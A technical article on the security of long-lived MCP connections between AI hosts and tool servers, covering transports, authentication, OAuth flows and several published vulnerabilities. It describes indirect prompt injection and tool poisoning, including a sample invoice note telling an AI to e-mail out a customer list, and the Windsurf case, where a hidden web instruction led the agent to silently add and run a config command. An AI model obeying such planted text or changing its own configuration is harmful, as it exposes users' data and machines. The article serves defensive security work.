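# Security of Long-Lived Connections Between AI Models and External Tools

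## How a persistent tool connection works

A large language model produces text and cannot open a file, query a database or send an e-mail by itself. To use a tool, the model writes a request, and the application around it has the tool run and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to the outside programs, called servers, that supply such tools. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. ChatGPT and code editors such as Visual Studio Code and Cursor now support it too. The project's release announcement of July 2026 reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software libraries (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Claude's directory listed more than 950 servers at the time, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP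 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

A persistent tool connection can stay open for hours or days. Text, files and credentials cross it in both directions, and some of the text reaches a model that may act on it. An attacker's options depend on the stage of the connection. For example, starting a server exposes the user's machine, and calling a tool exposes the model to whatever the tool returns.

How a persistent tool connection works also depends on the protocol version. MCP names its revisions by date. Under the 2025-11-25 revision, each connection opens with a handshake, and a server can keep a session, a continuing exchange whose state carries over from one message to the next. The 2026-07-28 revision removed both the handshake and sessions, but software built for the older revision is still in use.

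### Host, client and server

The *host* is the AI application in which the user works, such as a chat assistant or a code editor. It contains the model and controls what the model sees and may do. The *server* is an outside program that offers tools and data. It may run on the user's computer or on someone else's. The *client* is a component inside the host that manages the connection to one server, so the host runs a separate client for each server. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* (2025), Visual Studio Code creates one client to connect to the server of Sentry, an error-tracking service, and another to connect to a server for local files.

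A single request and reply would be enough to look up the weather, but other work needs more than one exchange. The host has to learn which tools exist before the model can pick one, and the list may change while the user is working. An export or a test run can take minutes, and the user will want to see its progress. During a call, a server may need an answer that only the user can give. Some tools act on something that stays open between calls, such as a browser window, so the second call has to reach the same window as the first.

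MCP is also meant to keep servers separate. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and that the full history stays with the host. But the host typically combines the tools of every connected server into one list for the model, and MCP lets the host decide how to manage what the model reads. The separation therefore doesn't extend to the model's context, which contains text from all the servers.

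### The two transports

MCP messages follow JSON-RPC, a convention for calling functions in another program by exchanging JSON objects. A request contains an `id`, a `method` and usually some `params`. The response repeats the `id`. A notification has no `id` and gets no reply.

With the *stdio transport*, the client starts the server as a child process on the same machine, writes messages to the process's standard input, one per line, and reads replies from its standard output. The server typically has a single client, and the transport needs no network port.

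With *Streamable HTTP*, the server runs independently and can serve many clients at once. The client sends every message as a separate HTTP POST to one address. The server may answer with a single JSON object or hold the response open and send a series of messages as Server-Sent Events (SSE), a web standard for streaming. Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025), in its 2025-11-25 rules, also allows the client to open a stream with an HTTP GET, which the server can use to send messages when no call is under way.

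### One connection under the 2025-11-25 revision

For example, an accountant's desktop assistant (the host) connects over Streamable HTTP to a server that manages invoices. The client first sends an `initialize` message with the protocol revision it uses and the optional features it supports. Real messages also include the field `"jsonrpc": "2.0"`, which the examples omit.

```json
{"id": 1, "method": "initialize",
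 "params": {"clientInfo": {"name": "desk-assistant", "version": "4.2"},
            "capabilities": {"elicitation": {"form": {}}},
            "protocolVersion": "2025-11-25"}}
```

The server replies with a list of its own features. This exchange is *capability negotiation*, and under the lifecycle rules of the Model Context Protocol both sides may afterwards use only what they negotiated. A server that keeps sessions adds a *session ID* in a header of the same reply:

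```http
Mcp-Session-Id: c41f-example

{"id": 1, "result": {
   "serverInfo": {"name": "invoice-server", "version": "1.8"},
   "capabilities": {"tools": {"listChanged": true}},
   "protocolVersion": "2025-11-25"}}
```

The client has to repeat that header on every later request. Each side fills in its own name in `clientInfo` and `serverInfo`; the fields help with debugging and compatibility, and they prove nothing about who is at the other end. The reply may also include a free-text field called `instructions`. The client then confirms that it is ready, and the server acknowledges with an empty HTTP response:

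```json
{"method": "notifications/initialized"}
```

Now the client can find out what the server offers.

```json
{"id": 2, "method": "tools/list"}
```

```json
{"id": 2, "result": {"tools": [
   {"name": "export_invoices",
    "description": "Export one month of invoices as a spreadsheet",
    "inputSchema": {"type": "object",
                    "required": ["month"],
                    "properties": {"month": {"type": "string"}}}}]}}
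```

Each entry is a *tool definition*, which consists of a name, a description and an input schema. The model reads it to decide when and how to call the tool. When the accountant types "export the March invoices", the model selects `export_invoices` and fills in the month, and the client sends the call. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025) recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but lets the host decide how to provide this option.

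```json
{"id": 3, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"_meta": {"progressToken": "exp-3"},
            "name": "export_invoices",
            "arguments": {"month": "2026-03"}}}
```

The `progressToken` is a request for news. If the server supplies any, it quotes the token, and under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Progress* (2025) the progress value must rise with each notification:

```json
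{"method": "notifications/progress",
 "params": {"total": 100, "progress": 40, "progressToken": "exp-3"}}
```

At this point the server finds some draft invoices and cannot tell whether the accountant wants them. It puts a request of its own on the open response stream, and the client owes the reply. This is *elicitation*, in which a server asks the user for information through the host. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* gives the message its form:

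```json
{"id": "srv-1", "method": "elicitation/create",
 "params": {"message": "Include draft invoices?",
            "mode": "form",
            "requestedSchema": {"type": "object",
              "properties": {"drafts": {"type": "boolean"}}}}}
```

```json
{"id": "srv-1", "result": {"content": {"drafts": false}, "action": "accept"}}
```

A similar request, *sampling*, lets a server get a completion from the host's model. Once the server has its answer, it finishes the export and returns the result of the original call. The host passes the text to the model as part of the conversation.

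```json
{"id": 3, "result": {"content": [
   {"type": "text", "text": "Exported 41 invoices to march.xlsx"}]}}
```

MCP has no shutdown message. Over HTTP, a client that has finished with a session should send an HTTP DELETE with the session ID, although the server may refuse it. The server can also end the session at any time, after which it responds to that ID with a 404 error and the client has to start again from `initialize`. A dropped network connection does not by itself end the session, and under the 2025-11-25 rules it should not be treated as a cancellation. If the server supports resuming streams, the client can reconnect and continue after the last event it received. Over stdio, the client closes the server's input and waits for the process to exit. If it does not, the client sends a termination signal, then kills the process if that fails.

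### The same call under the 2026-07-28 revision

In the newer revision the accountant's export can be the first message the server ever receives from this client:

```http
POST /mcp
Mcp-Name: export_invoices
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"id": 1, "method": "tools/call", "params": {
   "arguments": {"month": "2026-03"},
   "name": "export_invoices",
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {"elicitation": {"form": {}}},
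     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {"name": "desk-assistant",


"version": "4.2"}}}}
```

Every request now carries in `_meta` the information that the handshake used to establish once, so any copy of a server can answer any request. A client can learn the server's features in advance by calling `server/discover`, which every server must support. The extra headers repeat parts of the body so that gateways and load balancers can route a request without parsing the body. However, a gateway might approve the tool named in the header while the server runs a different one named in the body. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) therefore requires a server that reads the body to reject any request whose headers and body don't match.

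The server also may no longer send its own request to ask the question about draft invoices. Instead, it replies with the result type `input_required` and includes the question. The client collects the answer and sends the whole call again with the answer attached. The reply may also contain a `requestState`, a value that the client returns unchanged so that the server doesn't have to keep a record of the first attempt. According to Model Context Protocol's (2026) account of the release candidate, one benefit is that every such prompt now traces back to something the user or the agent started.

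Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* has the full list of differences. In outline, for Streamable HTTP:

| | 2025-11-25 | 2026-07-28 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | `initialize`, a reply, then `notifications/initialized` | No handshake; `server/discover` is optional for the client |
| Link between requests | Session ID in a header, if the server issues one | None in the protocol; a server may return state handles |
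| Input from the user | Server sends a request on an open stream | Server returns `input_required`; client repeats the call |
| News of changes | Stream that the client opens with GET | Stream that the client opens with `subscriptions/listen` |
| Client closes the stream during a call | Does not count as cancelling | Cancels the call |
| Connection breaks during a call | Client may be able to resume the stream | Client sends the request again under a new `id` |
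| End | DELETE with the session ID | No session to end |

Neither form of the call shows whose invoices the server should open. To determine that, a remote server commonly relies on a *bearer token*, a string that the client sends in HTTP's `Authorization` header. The server can check that the token is genuine and still valid, but it cannot tell from the token alone whether the sender owns it or stole it, so the token works for whoever holds it. Clients usually obtain tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets users grant an application limited access to their accounts. Model Context Protocol's *Support for the MCP base protocol* documents MCP's Go library, which attaches the token to every request and, on the server side, checks the token's expiry and permissions each time. A thief who copies a token can therefore keep making calls until it expires or someone revokes it.

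### What still persists

The project calls the new revision stateless, which describes single requests. A good deal still lasts from one request to the next.

The client starts a local server on the stdio transport as a process and later stops it. While it runs, the server can keep data in memory, hold files open and retain whatever access the operating system allows it. Removing the handshake does not change this.

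A stream can also stay open to notify a client of changes. The client sends `subscriptions/listen` with a filter, for example for changes to the tool list. Under Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), the server first acknowledges the parts of the filter it will honour, then sends only those kinds of notification until either side closes the stream or the connection fails. After reconnecting, the client has to subscribe again.

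A server can handle long-running work as a *task*. It answers the tool call immediately with an identifier, which the client uses to check on the work, supply further input or cancel it. Tasks began as an experimental part of the 2025-11-25 revision and are now an optional extension. The redesign dropped the method for listing tasks because, without sessions, a server cannot safely limit the list to the requesting client's own tasks.

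For other state, a server can return a *state handle*, an identifier in a tool result that the model passes back as an argument in later calls. In the standard example, one tool creates a shopping basket and returns a `basket_id`, which the model passes to the tool that adds an item. Unlike the session ID, which travelled in a header the model could not see, a state handle passes through the model's text.

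To accommodate older deployments, the Model Context Protocol specification permits clients and servers to support several revisions at once, and the official libraries do. The Go client tries `server/discover` first and falls back to `initialize`. The TypeScript library can serve both revisions, which Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions* places in a "legacy" and a "modern" era. Anthropic said on the day of release that support for the new revision was still rolling out in its own products.

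The 2026-07-28 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) removed sessions and the handshake outright, so the protocol's deprecation window does not cover them. Session-based servers have no fixed end date and can keep running for as long as their operators maintain them and clients still support the older revision. The window, which lasts at least twelve months, applies to features that remain in the new revision but are due for removal, including sampling, the older HTTP+SSE transport and one method of registering OAuth clients. It starts with the release of the revision that first marks a feature as deprecated, so these features can be removed only in a revision published on or after 28 July 2027.

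### Four attackers

The attacks on these connections come from four positions.

The operator of a *malicious or compromised server* may have intended harm from the start, or someone else may have broken into a legitimate server or inserted malicious code into an update. The server supplies the tool definitions and results that the model reads, and it can send the user questions. A local server already runs code on the user's machine. The 2025-11-25 Model Context Protocol specification therefore requires clients to treat a tool's annotations, which describe how the tool behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

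*Someone who plants text in data the tools fetch* controls neither end of the connection. Suppose a supplier adds a sentence to an invoice's notes field telling any AI assistant that reads it to e-mail the customer list to an outside address. The invoice server works as intended, and the accountant has asked only for a summary. The tool fetches the invoice, the host adds the text to the conversation, and the model may follow the sentence as though the accountant had typed it. An attack that hides instructions in content the model reads is called *indirect prompt injection*.

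Prompt injection works because a model takes in everything as one sequence of text. Hosts mark which parts came from the user and which from a tool, and developers train models to respect the marks, but nothing enforces this learned tendency the way a parser enforces the difference between code and data. The damage depends on what else the model can reach. For example, an assistant that cannot send anything out cannot mail a customer list, even if an invoice it reads contains instructions to do so. A malicious server can use the same technique in its own results or in a tool definition, where it is called tool poisoning.

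*Another user or tenant of the same server* has a legitimate account and wants someone else's access. Model Context Protocol (2025) describes a case in which Alice makes a call that requires permission from a third-party service, and the server produces a link for granting it. Alice tricks Bob, who uses the same server, into opening the link. Bob approves, thinking he is connecting his own account, and the server stores his access under Alice's identity. The 2025-11-25 rules require the server to verify that the person who completes the process also started it.

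*A website or network attacker who reaches a listening port* needs no account. Some local servers use Streamable HTTP instead of stdio, so any program that can reach the port, including a web page open in the user's browser, can try to send them messages. Browsers normally restrict what one site can read from another. In DNS rebinding, the attacker gets around this by pointing a domain name first at their own web server and then at the victim's machine, so that the browser treats the two as one site. Both revisions require a server to reject requests with an invalid `Origin` header, which names the site a request came from, and recommend that local servers accept connections only from the same machine.

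### The order of the stages

Calls, questions to the user and notifications overlap once a connection is running, but the stages come into play in roughly this order:

1. The host starts a local server, or a server opens a port and waits for connections.
2. The client of a remote server obtains a bearer token, if the server requires one.
3. The client learns what the server offers. Under 2025-11-25 it completes the handshake and sends `tools/list`; under 2026-07-28 it can send `tools/list` straight away.
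4. The model selects a tool, the client calls it, and the result enters the model's context.
5. During a call, the server may request information from the user or, until MCP removes sampling, a completion from the model.
6. Between calls, a session ID or a state handle connects later work to earlier work.
7. Notifications arrive and tasks run in the background.
8. The client closes its streams, ends the session if there is one, and stops any local server it started. Bearer tokens can remain valid after this, and remote tasks can go on running.

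## Starting local servers and exposing listening ports

Starting a local server or opening a listening port can put a machine at risk before anyone presents a credential or the model reads anything from the server. An attacker who can choose the command that starts the server, or who can reach the open port, may be able to take over the machine without deceiving the model.

### A local server starts with a command

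A host that uses the stdio transport has to know how to start each server, and it usually keeps this information in a configuration file. If the accountant's invoice server ran locally, its entry might look like this:

```json
{"mcpServers": {
   "invoices": {"command": "npx",
                "args": ["-y", "@example/invoice-server"]}}}
```

`npx` runs a JavaScript package, downloading it first if the machine does not have it. The client runs the command under the accountant's user account, so the new process can open any file the accountant can, unless the host or the operating system restricts it.

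The command doesn't have to start an MCP server. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that MCP's official libraries run any other command too, and return an error only after it has run, when they find no server at the other end.

Model Context Protocol's security guidance for the 2026-07-28 revision warns that an attacker can put a malicious command in a configuration that the user installs, or hide malicious code in the server package itself. Cantina, a security company, reproduces the guidance's example of a malicious command. It starts a package in the normal way and then uploads the user's SSH key, a file that lets the user log in to other machines. (Malicious authorisation URLs and tool arguments can also get commands run, but only later in the connection.)

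### Who gets to write the command

In 2026, OX Security reported that many products let outsiders supply this command. Some are web platforms, where the command runs on the operator's machines. LangFlow, an open-source tool for building AI applications, accepts stdio entries on its settings page. The page requires a session token, but LangFlow issues one to any visitor without requiring a login. OX found more than 915 LangFlow installations reachable from the internet. Letta, a platform for AI agents, offered only remote transports in its web form, but its back end also accepted stdio entries. OX altered the form's request and ran commands on Letta's production servers.

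Flowise, another tool for building agents, already guarded against this problem by permitting only certain programs and stripping special characters from the input. OX got past both controls using `npx`, a permitted program with an option that runs whatever command follows it. If a permitted program can start others, the list therefore has to specify its allowed arguments too.

Windsurf is a code editor whose AI agent can edit the editor's own MCP configuration. In OX's test, the victim copied a prompt from an attacker's website, and the site then served Windsurf a hidden instruction to add a stdio entry. Windsurf edited the file without showing the change, then ran the entry's command. The flaw is publicly catalogued as CVE-2026-30615. OX also lists Cursor, Visual Studio Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI as vulnerable, but in those products the user had to take some further action. OX also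 got a malicious trial entry into 9 of 11 MCP registries, the directories where users look for servers.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* estimates that up to 200,000 instances are vulnerable. The estimate is based on a count of publicly accessible servers, which flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* puts at 7,374. OX also ran commands on six live production platforms. Three of the ten products in OX's list of CVEs had a patch at publication.

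### The maintainers' reply

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026 and proposed changes to the official libraries. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic had donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation a month earlier, but Anthropic still defended the design. It replied that running a command is an explicit part of how stdio servers work and, as flyingpenguin quotes it, that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". LangChain, whose adapter library passes the command on unchanged, answered that application authors must check input from untrusted sources. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published by bdtechtalks, reports that Microsoft also called the behaviour expected and that makers of code editors argued that users must decide which workspaces to trust.

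The Model Context Protocol project's own security policy likewise treats a malicious local server as having full code execution from the moment it runs, and warns that the libraries' stdio transport "is not a sandbox". ARMO, another security vendor, adds that developers' machines have long been full of files that run commands, such as editor task files, Git hooks and package install scripts.

This reply is convincing when the user picks the command and runs it on their own machine, because someone who can edit their own configuration file can already run programs. But it does not excuse LangFlow or Letta, where a stranger picks the command and the operator's machine runs it, or Windsurf, where the command comes from a website. Those are flaws in the applications, as Anthropic and LangChain maintain, but the developers were using a library function that gave no sign of how dangerous its input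 was.

OX suggested that developers either define the allowed commands in advance or set an explicit "unsafe" flag before the library accepts arbitrary ones. A fixed list would suit a web platform, whose operator knows which servers it offers, better than a desktop host, whose users choose which servers to install. The flag would not block an attack by itself, but it would be hard for a developer to overlook. OX's report predates the 2026-07-28 revision, in which the client still starts stdio servers by running a command.

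### Consent and sandboxing

MCP's guidance requires any client with one-click installation of local servers to ask for consent before it runs anything. The client must show the exact command with all its arguments, without shortening it, since the malicious part could come at the end. It must also mark the command as potentially dangerous, wait for explicit approval and let the user cancel. Cantina traces the rule to SEP-1024, a proposal that made it a formal requirement for clients.

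Users learn little about a program's code by approving the command that starts it. The `npx` entry above looks the same whether the package is safe or malicious, and the publisher can release a different version after the user has approved it. The rule also applies only to one-click installation, so it would not have stopped OX's altered request to Letta, and it does not clearly cover an entry that an agent writes into a file. A host can reduce that last risk by denying its agent access to the configuration file or by asking the user for approval again whenever an entry changes.

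A sandbox limits the damage if the user approves the wrong thing. The guidance recommends, but does not require, that clients start servers with minimal privileges and restricted access to files and the network, and let the user grant more if needed. The invoice server might get access to one folder and network access to one accounting service's address. With those limits, a malicious version could not read the accountant's SSH key, but it could still falsify the invoices. The project's security policy leaves this isolation to whoever deploys the server. The Model Context Protocol's security group lists stdio process isolation among the topics it shares with the group responsible for transports.

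### How a web page reaches a local port

When a local server uses a port, developers often have it listen only on localhost, the computer's name for itself (usually the address 127.0.0.1), which other machines cannot reach. But the user's browser is on the same machine, and it runs scripts from every site the user opens.

Browsers restrict these scripts with the same-origin policy. An origin is a combination of scheme, host name and port, such as `https`, `example.com` and 443. A script can read replies only from its own origin, unless another server gives it permission. The browser will still send some simple requests to other origins, including an ordinary GET, but it withholds the reply from the script. If the request alone makes a local server do something harmful, the attacker doesn't need the reply. This attack is called cross-site request forgery.

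MCP's Streamable HTTP transport uses POST requests with JSON bodies, which a browser will not send to another origin without that server's permission. DNS rebinding gets around this by making the local server appear to share the page's origin:

1. The attacker registers a domain and controls its name server, which translates the domain name into an IP address. The attacker also serves a web page from the domain, on the same port number that the local server uses.
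2. The user opens the page. The browser looks up the domain, receives the address of the attacker's web server and loads a script from it.
3. The attacker changes the name server's answer to 127.0.0.1. The first answer was valid for only a few seconds, so the browser soon has to look up the domain again.
4. The script sends a request to its own domain, and the browser now connects to the local server. The scheme, host name and port are all unchanged, so the browser lets the script read the reply.
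5. The script can now list and call tools as any MCP client would, after a handshake if the server uses the 2025-11-25 revision.

The attacker cannot hide the domain name, because the browser puts it in the `Host` header of every request. A local server that accepts only names such as `localhost` in that header will reject the request. The `Origin` check that both revisions require also blocks the attacker's POST requests. But browsers generally omit `Origin` when a page sends a GET request to its own origin, so a server that answers GET requests needs the `Host` check too.

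### The MCP Inspector flaw

The MCP Inspector is the official tool for testing MCP servers. It has a web interface and a proxy, which listens on port 6277 and connects the interface to the server under test. The proxy can start that server over stdio, using a command it receives in a request. Before version 0.14.1, the proxy did not check who had sent the request.

Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, showed how a web page could exploit this. A developer follows the quickstart guide and runs `mcp dev`, which starts the proxy in the background, and then opens a malicious page. A script on the page sends a GET request to port 6277 with a command in its parameters, and the proxy runs the command. Lumelsky sent the request to 0.0.0.0, an address that reaches the same machine on many systems and that Chromium and Firefox still didn't block in mid-2025. Request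 forgery was enough because the script didn't need to read a reply. Lumelsky showed that DNS rebinding also worked.

OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), the flaw's entry in a public vulnerability database, confirms that unauthenticated requests could launch commands over stdio and rates the severity 9.4 out of 10. NIST, the US standards agency, classifies the weakness as missing authentication. The flaw was in the Inspector's proxy, not in any revision of MCP.

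Version 0.14.1, released in June 2025, made the proxy require a token by default and check the `Origin` and `Host` headers. A web page does not have the token, and the headers on its requests show where it comes from. But old copies can remain after an upgrade because some projects install their own Inspector alongside the developer's main one. Lumelsky also found Inspectors exposed to the whole internet, which an attacker could reach without a browser.

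### Cross-site WebSocket connections

A WebSocket is a two-way connection that stays open between a browser and a server. The same-origin policy does not restrict it, so a page can open a WebSocket to any server, including one on localhost, and read everything that comes back. The browser sends the page's origin in the opening request, but the server has to check it.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, runs in a terminal and has extensions that link it to code editors. The extension contained a local MCP server that used a WebSocket, which is not one of MCP's two standard transports. Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) describes how a website could connect to it:

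1. The user visits a page with the attacker's script, which could also arrive in an advertisement.
2. The script tries to open WebSockets to one local port after another. The extension did not use a fixed port, but a script can search the likely range.
3. The extension's server accepts the connection without asking for a credential.
4. The script sends `tools/list` to find out what the server offers, then `tools/call`. In Datadog's demonstration it read a file from the victim's machine.

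No model took part, so no defence against prompt injection would have helped.

The advisory text in Debian's *CVE-2025-52882* confirms the flaw in versions 0.2.116 to 1.0.23 of the extension for Visual Studio Code and its derivatives, and in early beta versions for JetBrains editors. It says that in Visual Studio Code, a web page could read arbitrary files, but could run code only if the user had a Jupyter notebook (a document containing runnable code) open and accepted a further step. Datadog's statement that visiting a website is enough therefore applies to reading files. OSV's *GHSA-9f65-56v6-gxw7* (2025) rates the severity 8.8.

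Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.24 by requiring a token for connections. The extension writes the token to a local file, and Claude Code reads it and presents it when connecting. A web page cannot read local files, so it cannot obtain the token.

### Protecting a local port

For local servers, MCP's guidance recommends stdio. If a server has to use HTTP, the guidance recommends a token or a restricted channel such as a Unix domain socket, a connection point that appears on the machine as a file with its own access permissions. These measures stop different attackers:

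| Measure | A web page in the user's browser | Another machine on the network | Another program under the same account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening on 127.0.0.1 only | Does not stop it | Stops it | Does not stop it |
| `Origin` and `Host` checks | Stop it | Do not stop it; it can forge both headers | Do not stop it |
| Token | Stops it | Stops it, unless the token leaks | Stops it only if the program cannot read the token |
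| Unix domain socket | Stops it | Stops it | Usually does not stop it |
| stdio | Stops it; there is no port | Stops it | Keeps it out of the connection, but it may edit the configuration |

The address 0.0.0.0 can be confusing because its meaning depends on how it is used. As the destination of a request, it often means the machine sending the request, as in the Inspector attack. But a server that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts connections on all of the machine's network interfaces, so anyone on the same Wi-Fi network may be able to reach it. Datadog mentions a flaw of this kind in MCP servers, called NeighborJack.

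### Remote servers without authentication

A remote server has to accept connections from other machines, so only authentication can keep out unauthorised users. MCP makes authorisation optional. Many implementations omit authentication, according to the US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026).

Censys, a company that scans the internet, began looking for MCP servers on 24 April 2026. Its probe requested each candidate's lists of tools, resources and prompts, but never called a tool. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 services at 8,758 IP addresses by 28 April, and over 21,000 services by 6 May. Much of the increase may be servers that already existed but that the scan had not yet found. Tool names suggest that 1,056 services offered direct database queries and 687 offered control of the underlying system. Around 90 had tools with names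 such as `run_command` or `shell_exec`.

A tool that appears in a server's list does not necessarily work. A server may show its tools to anyone but require a credential to call them, and some of the servers were evidently decoys or demonstrations. One was named "prod-corp-mcp-server" and displayed what looked like API keys, none of which appeared genuine.

Censys also found that 89.4% of the services used the 2025-03-26 revision, which it calls the latest, although two newer revisions were already out. The percentage may partly reflect which revision the probe proposed, because a server answers with the proposed revision if it supports it.

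Censys counted only servers that answered without a login, so its data cannot show what share of all servers they are. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a share. The researchers took 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected devices, sent each a handshake and confirmed 7,973 live servers. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without any authentication, 30.45% used OAuth, and 29% used a fixed token or API key. Most of the open servers in a random sample were tests or demonstrations, but one belonged to a company that had meant it for internal use. Anyone who connected to it could query more than 5,000 customer records, with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

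Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested how servers behave when someone calls their tools. The study gathered candidates from eleven sources, including certificate logs, package registries and MCP directories, and confirmed 640 servers in four runs between 15 and 24 July 2026. Padilla's testing program then sent crafted but limited requests to 414 of them and looked for telltale replies or delays. Padilla checked the strongest findings by hand and filed 68 security advisories, 19 of which were public at the time of writing. The three vulnerabilities that the paper describes in detail all involve the way a server handles tool arguments, so they would matter even on a server that required a login.

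The study's most prominent figure is that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth. A server without OAuth may still require an API key, so this figure doesn't show how many were open to anyone. The sample is also skewed, because Padilla excluded servers that answered the first probe with an authentication error. The third run gives a better measure of open access: 106 of 464 servers, or 23%, let anyone use their tools without a credential. That is well below the 40.55% in Zhou and colleagues' larger sample, but the two studies found their servers in different ways.

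Padilla also reports 687 "tool instances" that could run shell commands without a login, but gives no breakdown of that number. Censys reports the same number for a different measure, services with system control. Padilla's server counts are more useful. Padilla found at most 41 servers with open shell access in any one run.

Attackers also scan for MCP servers. *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026) reports that scanners probed one small, unremarkable web host for MCP servers during 14 days of logs. An operator therefore cannot count on an address staying unnoticed. The server should require a credential for every request, including requests for the tool list, and a server for internal use should not have a public address.

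Organisations can also scan their own networks for forgotten servers. A scan gives only a snapshot. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 no longer responded three days later. An outside scan also misses servers on private networks, and no network scan finds stdio servers, because they have no port. A scanner that recognises MCP only by its `initialize` handshake can miss servers that support only the 2026-07-28 revision. To find them, it has to send a request that revision supports, such as `server/discover`.

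## Authorising the connection

A remote server that holds private data needs to identify whose request it has received. For the 2026-07-28 revision, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) recommends OAuth for HTTP servers that restrict access. A stdio server should instead take its credentials from its environment, such as variables that the host sets when it starts the process.

With OAuth, an *authorisation server* signs the user in, asks for consent and issues a token, so the user never gives the client a password. The MCP server checks the token. One company may run both servers. The client often has no information about the authorisation server beforehand, so it gets the server's address from the MCP server. The operator of a malicious MCP server can supply any address.

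### From the first request to a token

Suppose the accountant connects the desktop assistant to a remote invoice server for the first time. Under the 2026-07-28 revision, the process runs as follows:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and gives the address of a metadata document:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer scope="invoices:read",
   resource_metadata="https://invoices.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
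```

2. The client fetches the document, which lists one or more authorisation servers, and picks one.
3. The client fetches the authorisation server's own metadata. This includes its `issuer` (the URL that identifies it), the address of its login page and the address of its token endpoint, where clients exchange codes for tokens.
4. The client registers, or identifies itself in some other way. The authorisation server now has a client ID and a redirect URI, the address to which it will return the user's browser.
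5. The client generates a random secret and opens the login page in the accountant's browser. The link contains the client ID, the redirect URI, a hash of the secret and a `resource` parameter that names the invoice server.
6. The accountant signs in and approves. The authorisation server sends the browser to the redirect URI with an authorisation code, and should add its own issuer URL in a parameter called `iss`.
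7. The client sends the code and the original secret to the token endpoint and receives an access token.
8. The client attaches the token to every request, and the invoice server checks it each time.

A malicious MCP server can influence most of these steps:

| Step | What a malicious server controls | What an attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refusal | The metadata address and the requested permissions (`scope`) | Make the client contact internal addresses; ask for too much access |
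| 2. Choice of authorisation server | The list of authorisation servers | Send the client to a fake login service, or to a real one whose tokens the attacker wants |
| 3. Login metadata | Every address in it, if the attacker also runs the listed authorisation server | Run commands on the user's machine; redirect credentials |
| 4. Registration | The registration address, if the attacker supplied the metadata | Receive what the client sends there |
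| 5–6. Login and consent | Nothing on a genuine login page; everything on a fake one | Collect the user's password on a fake page |
| 7. Exchange | The token endpoint, if the attacker supplied the metadata | Receive the code and the secret |
| 8. Tool calls | Its own handling of the token it receives | Try the token on other services |

The hash in step 5 and the secret in step 7 are together called PKCE. Someone who steals only the code cannot exchange it, because they cannot work out the secret from the hash. But PKCE does not protect against an attacker who started the process, since that attacker knows the secret.

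A connection that lasts for days usually outlives its first access token. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens, so a client may also receive a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. If the client cannot keep a long-term secret, as is typical of desktop software, the authorisation server has to replace the refresh token regularly. If a call made mid-connection needs more permissions than the access token carries, the server lists them in an error, and the client can send the user back to the login page to approve them.

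### How the client identifies itself

In ordinary OAuth, a developer registers an application with each service by hand. That is impractical for an MCP host whose users may connect it to any of thousands of servers. MCP therefore adopted *dynamic client registration*, in which the client sends its name and redirect URIs to the authorisation server and receives a client ID. Typically no one reviews the request, so an attacker can register a client just as easily.

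The 2026-07-28 revision deprecates this method in favour of *client ID metadata documents*, which Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) describes. The client ID is an HTTPS address where the developer publishes the application's name and permitted redirect URIs. The authorisation server fetches the document and rejects any request whose redirect URI is not in it. An attacker therefore can't use a well-known application's client ID to have the code sent to their own website.

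An attacker can get around this in two ways. They can publish a document on their own domain and hope that the user approves it. They can also exploit the fact that many desktop applications receive the code at a `localhost` address, since a malicious program on the same machine could use the real application's client ID and listen on that address. MCP requires the authorisation server to show the user the redirect URI's host name, and recommends an extra warning if the client has only `localhost` addresses.

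Metadata documents were still an internet draft in July 2026, when Parecki and Smith (2026) published a new version of *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports that only 3 of 78 MCP authorisation servers accepted them in early tests after the November 2025 revision made them the preferred method. Dynamic registration is also uncommon outside servers built for MCP. Obsidian found it at only 27 of 660 authorisation server endpoints.

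When Microsoft released its remote server for Azure DevOps in August 2026, Claude, ChatGPT and Cursor could not connect to it because Microsoft's login service, Entra, supported neither method (InfoQ, *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server Reaches GA*, 2026).

### The confused deputy attack

To get around such gaps, many operators put a proxy in front of an existing service. The proxy is an MCP server that acts as the authorisation server for MCP clients and lets them register dynamically. But it connects to the service as a single client, which the operator registered by hand, and it uses the same client ID for every MCP client.

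This arrangement can turn the proxy into a *confused deputy*, a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for an attacker. Suppose the accountant's invoice server is a proxy for an online accounting service:

1. The accountant connects normally and approves the proxy on the accounting service's consent page. The service stores a cookie in the browser to remember that this user has approved the proxy's client ID.
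2. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy, giving a redirect URI on the attacker's website.
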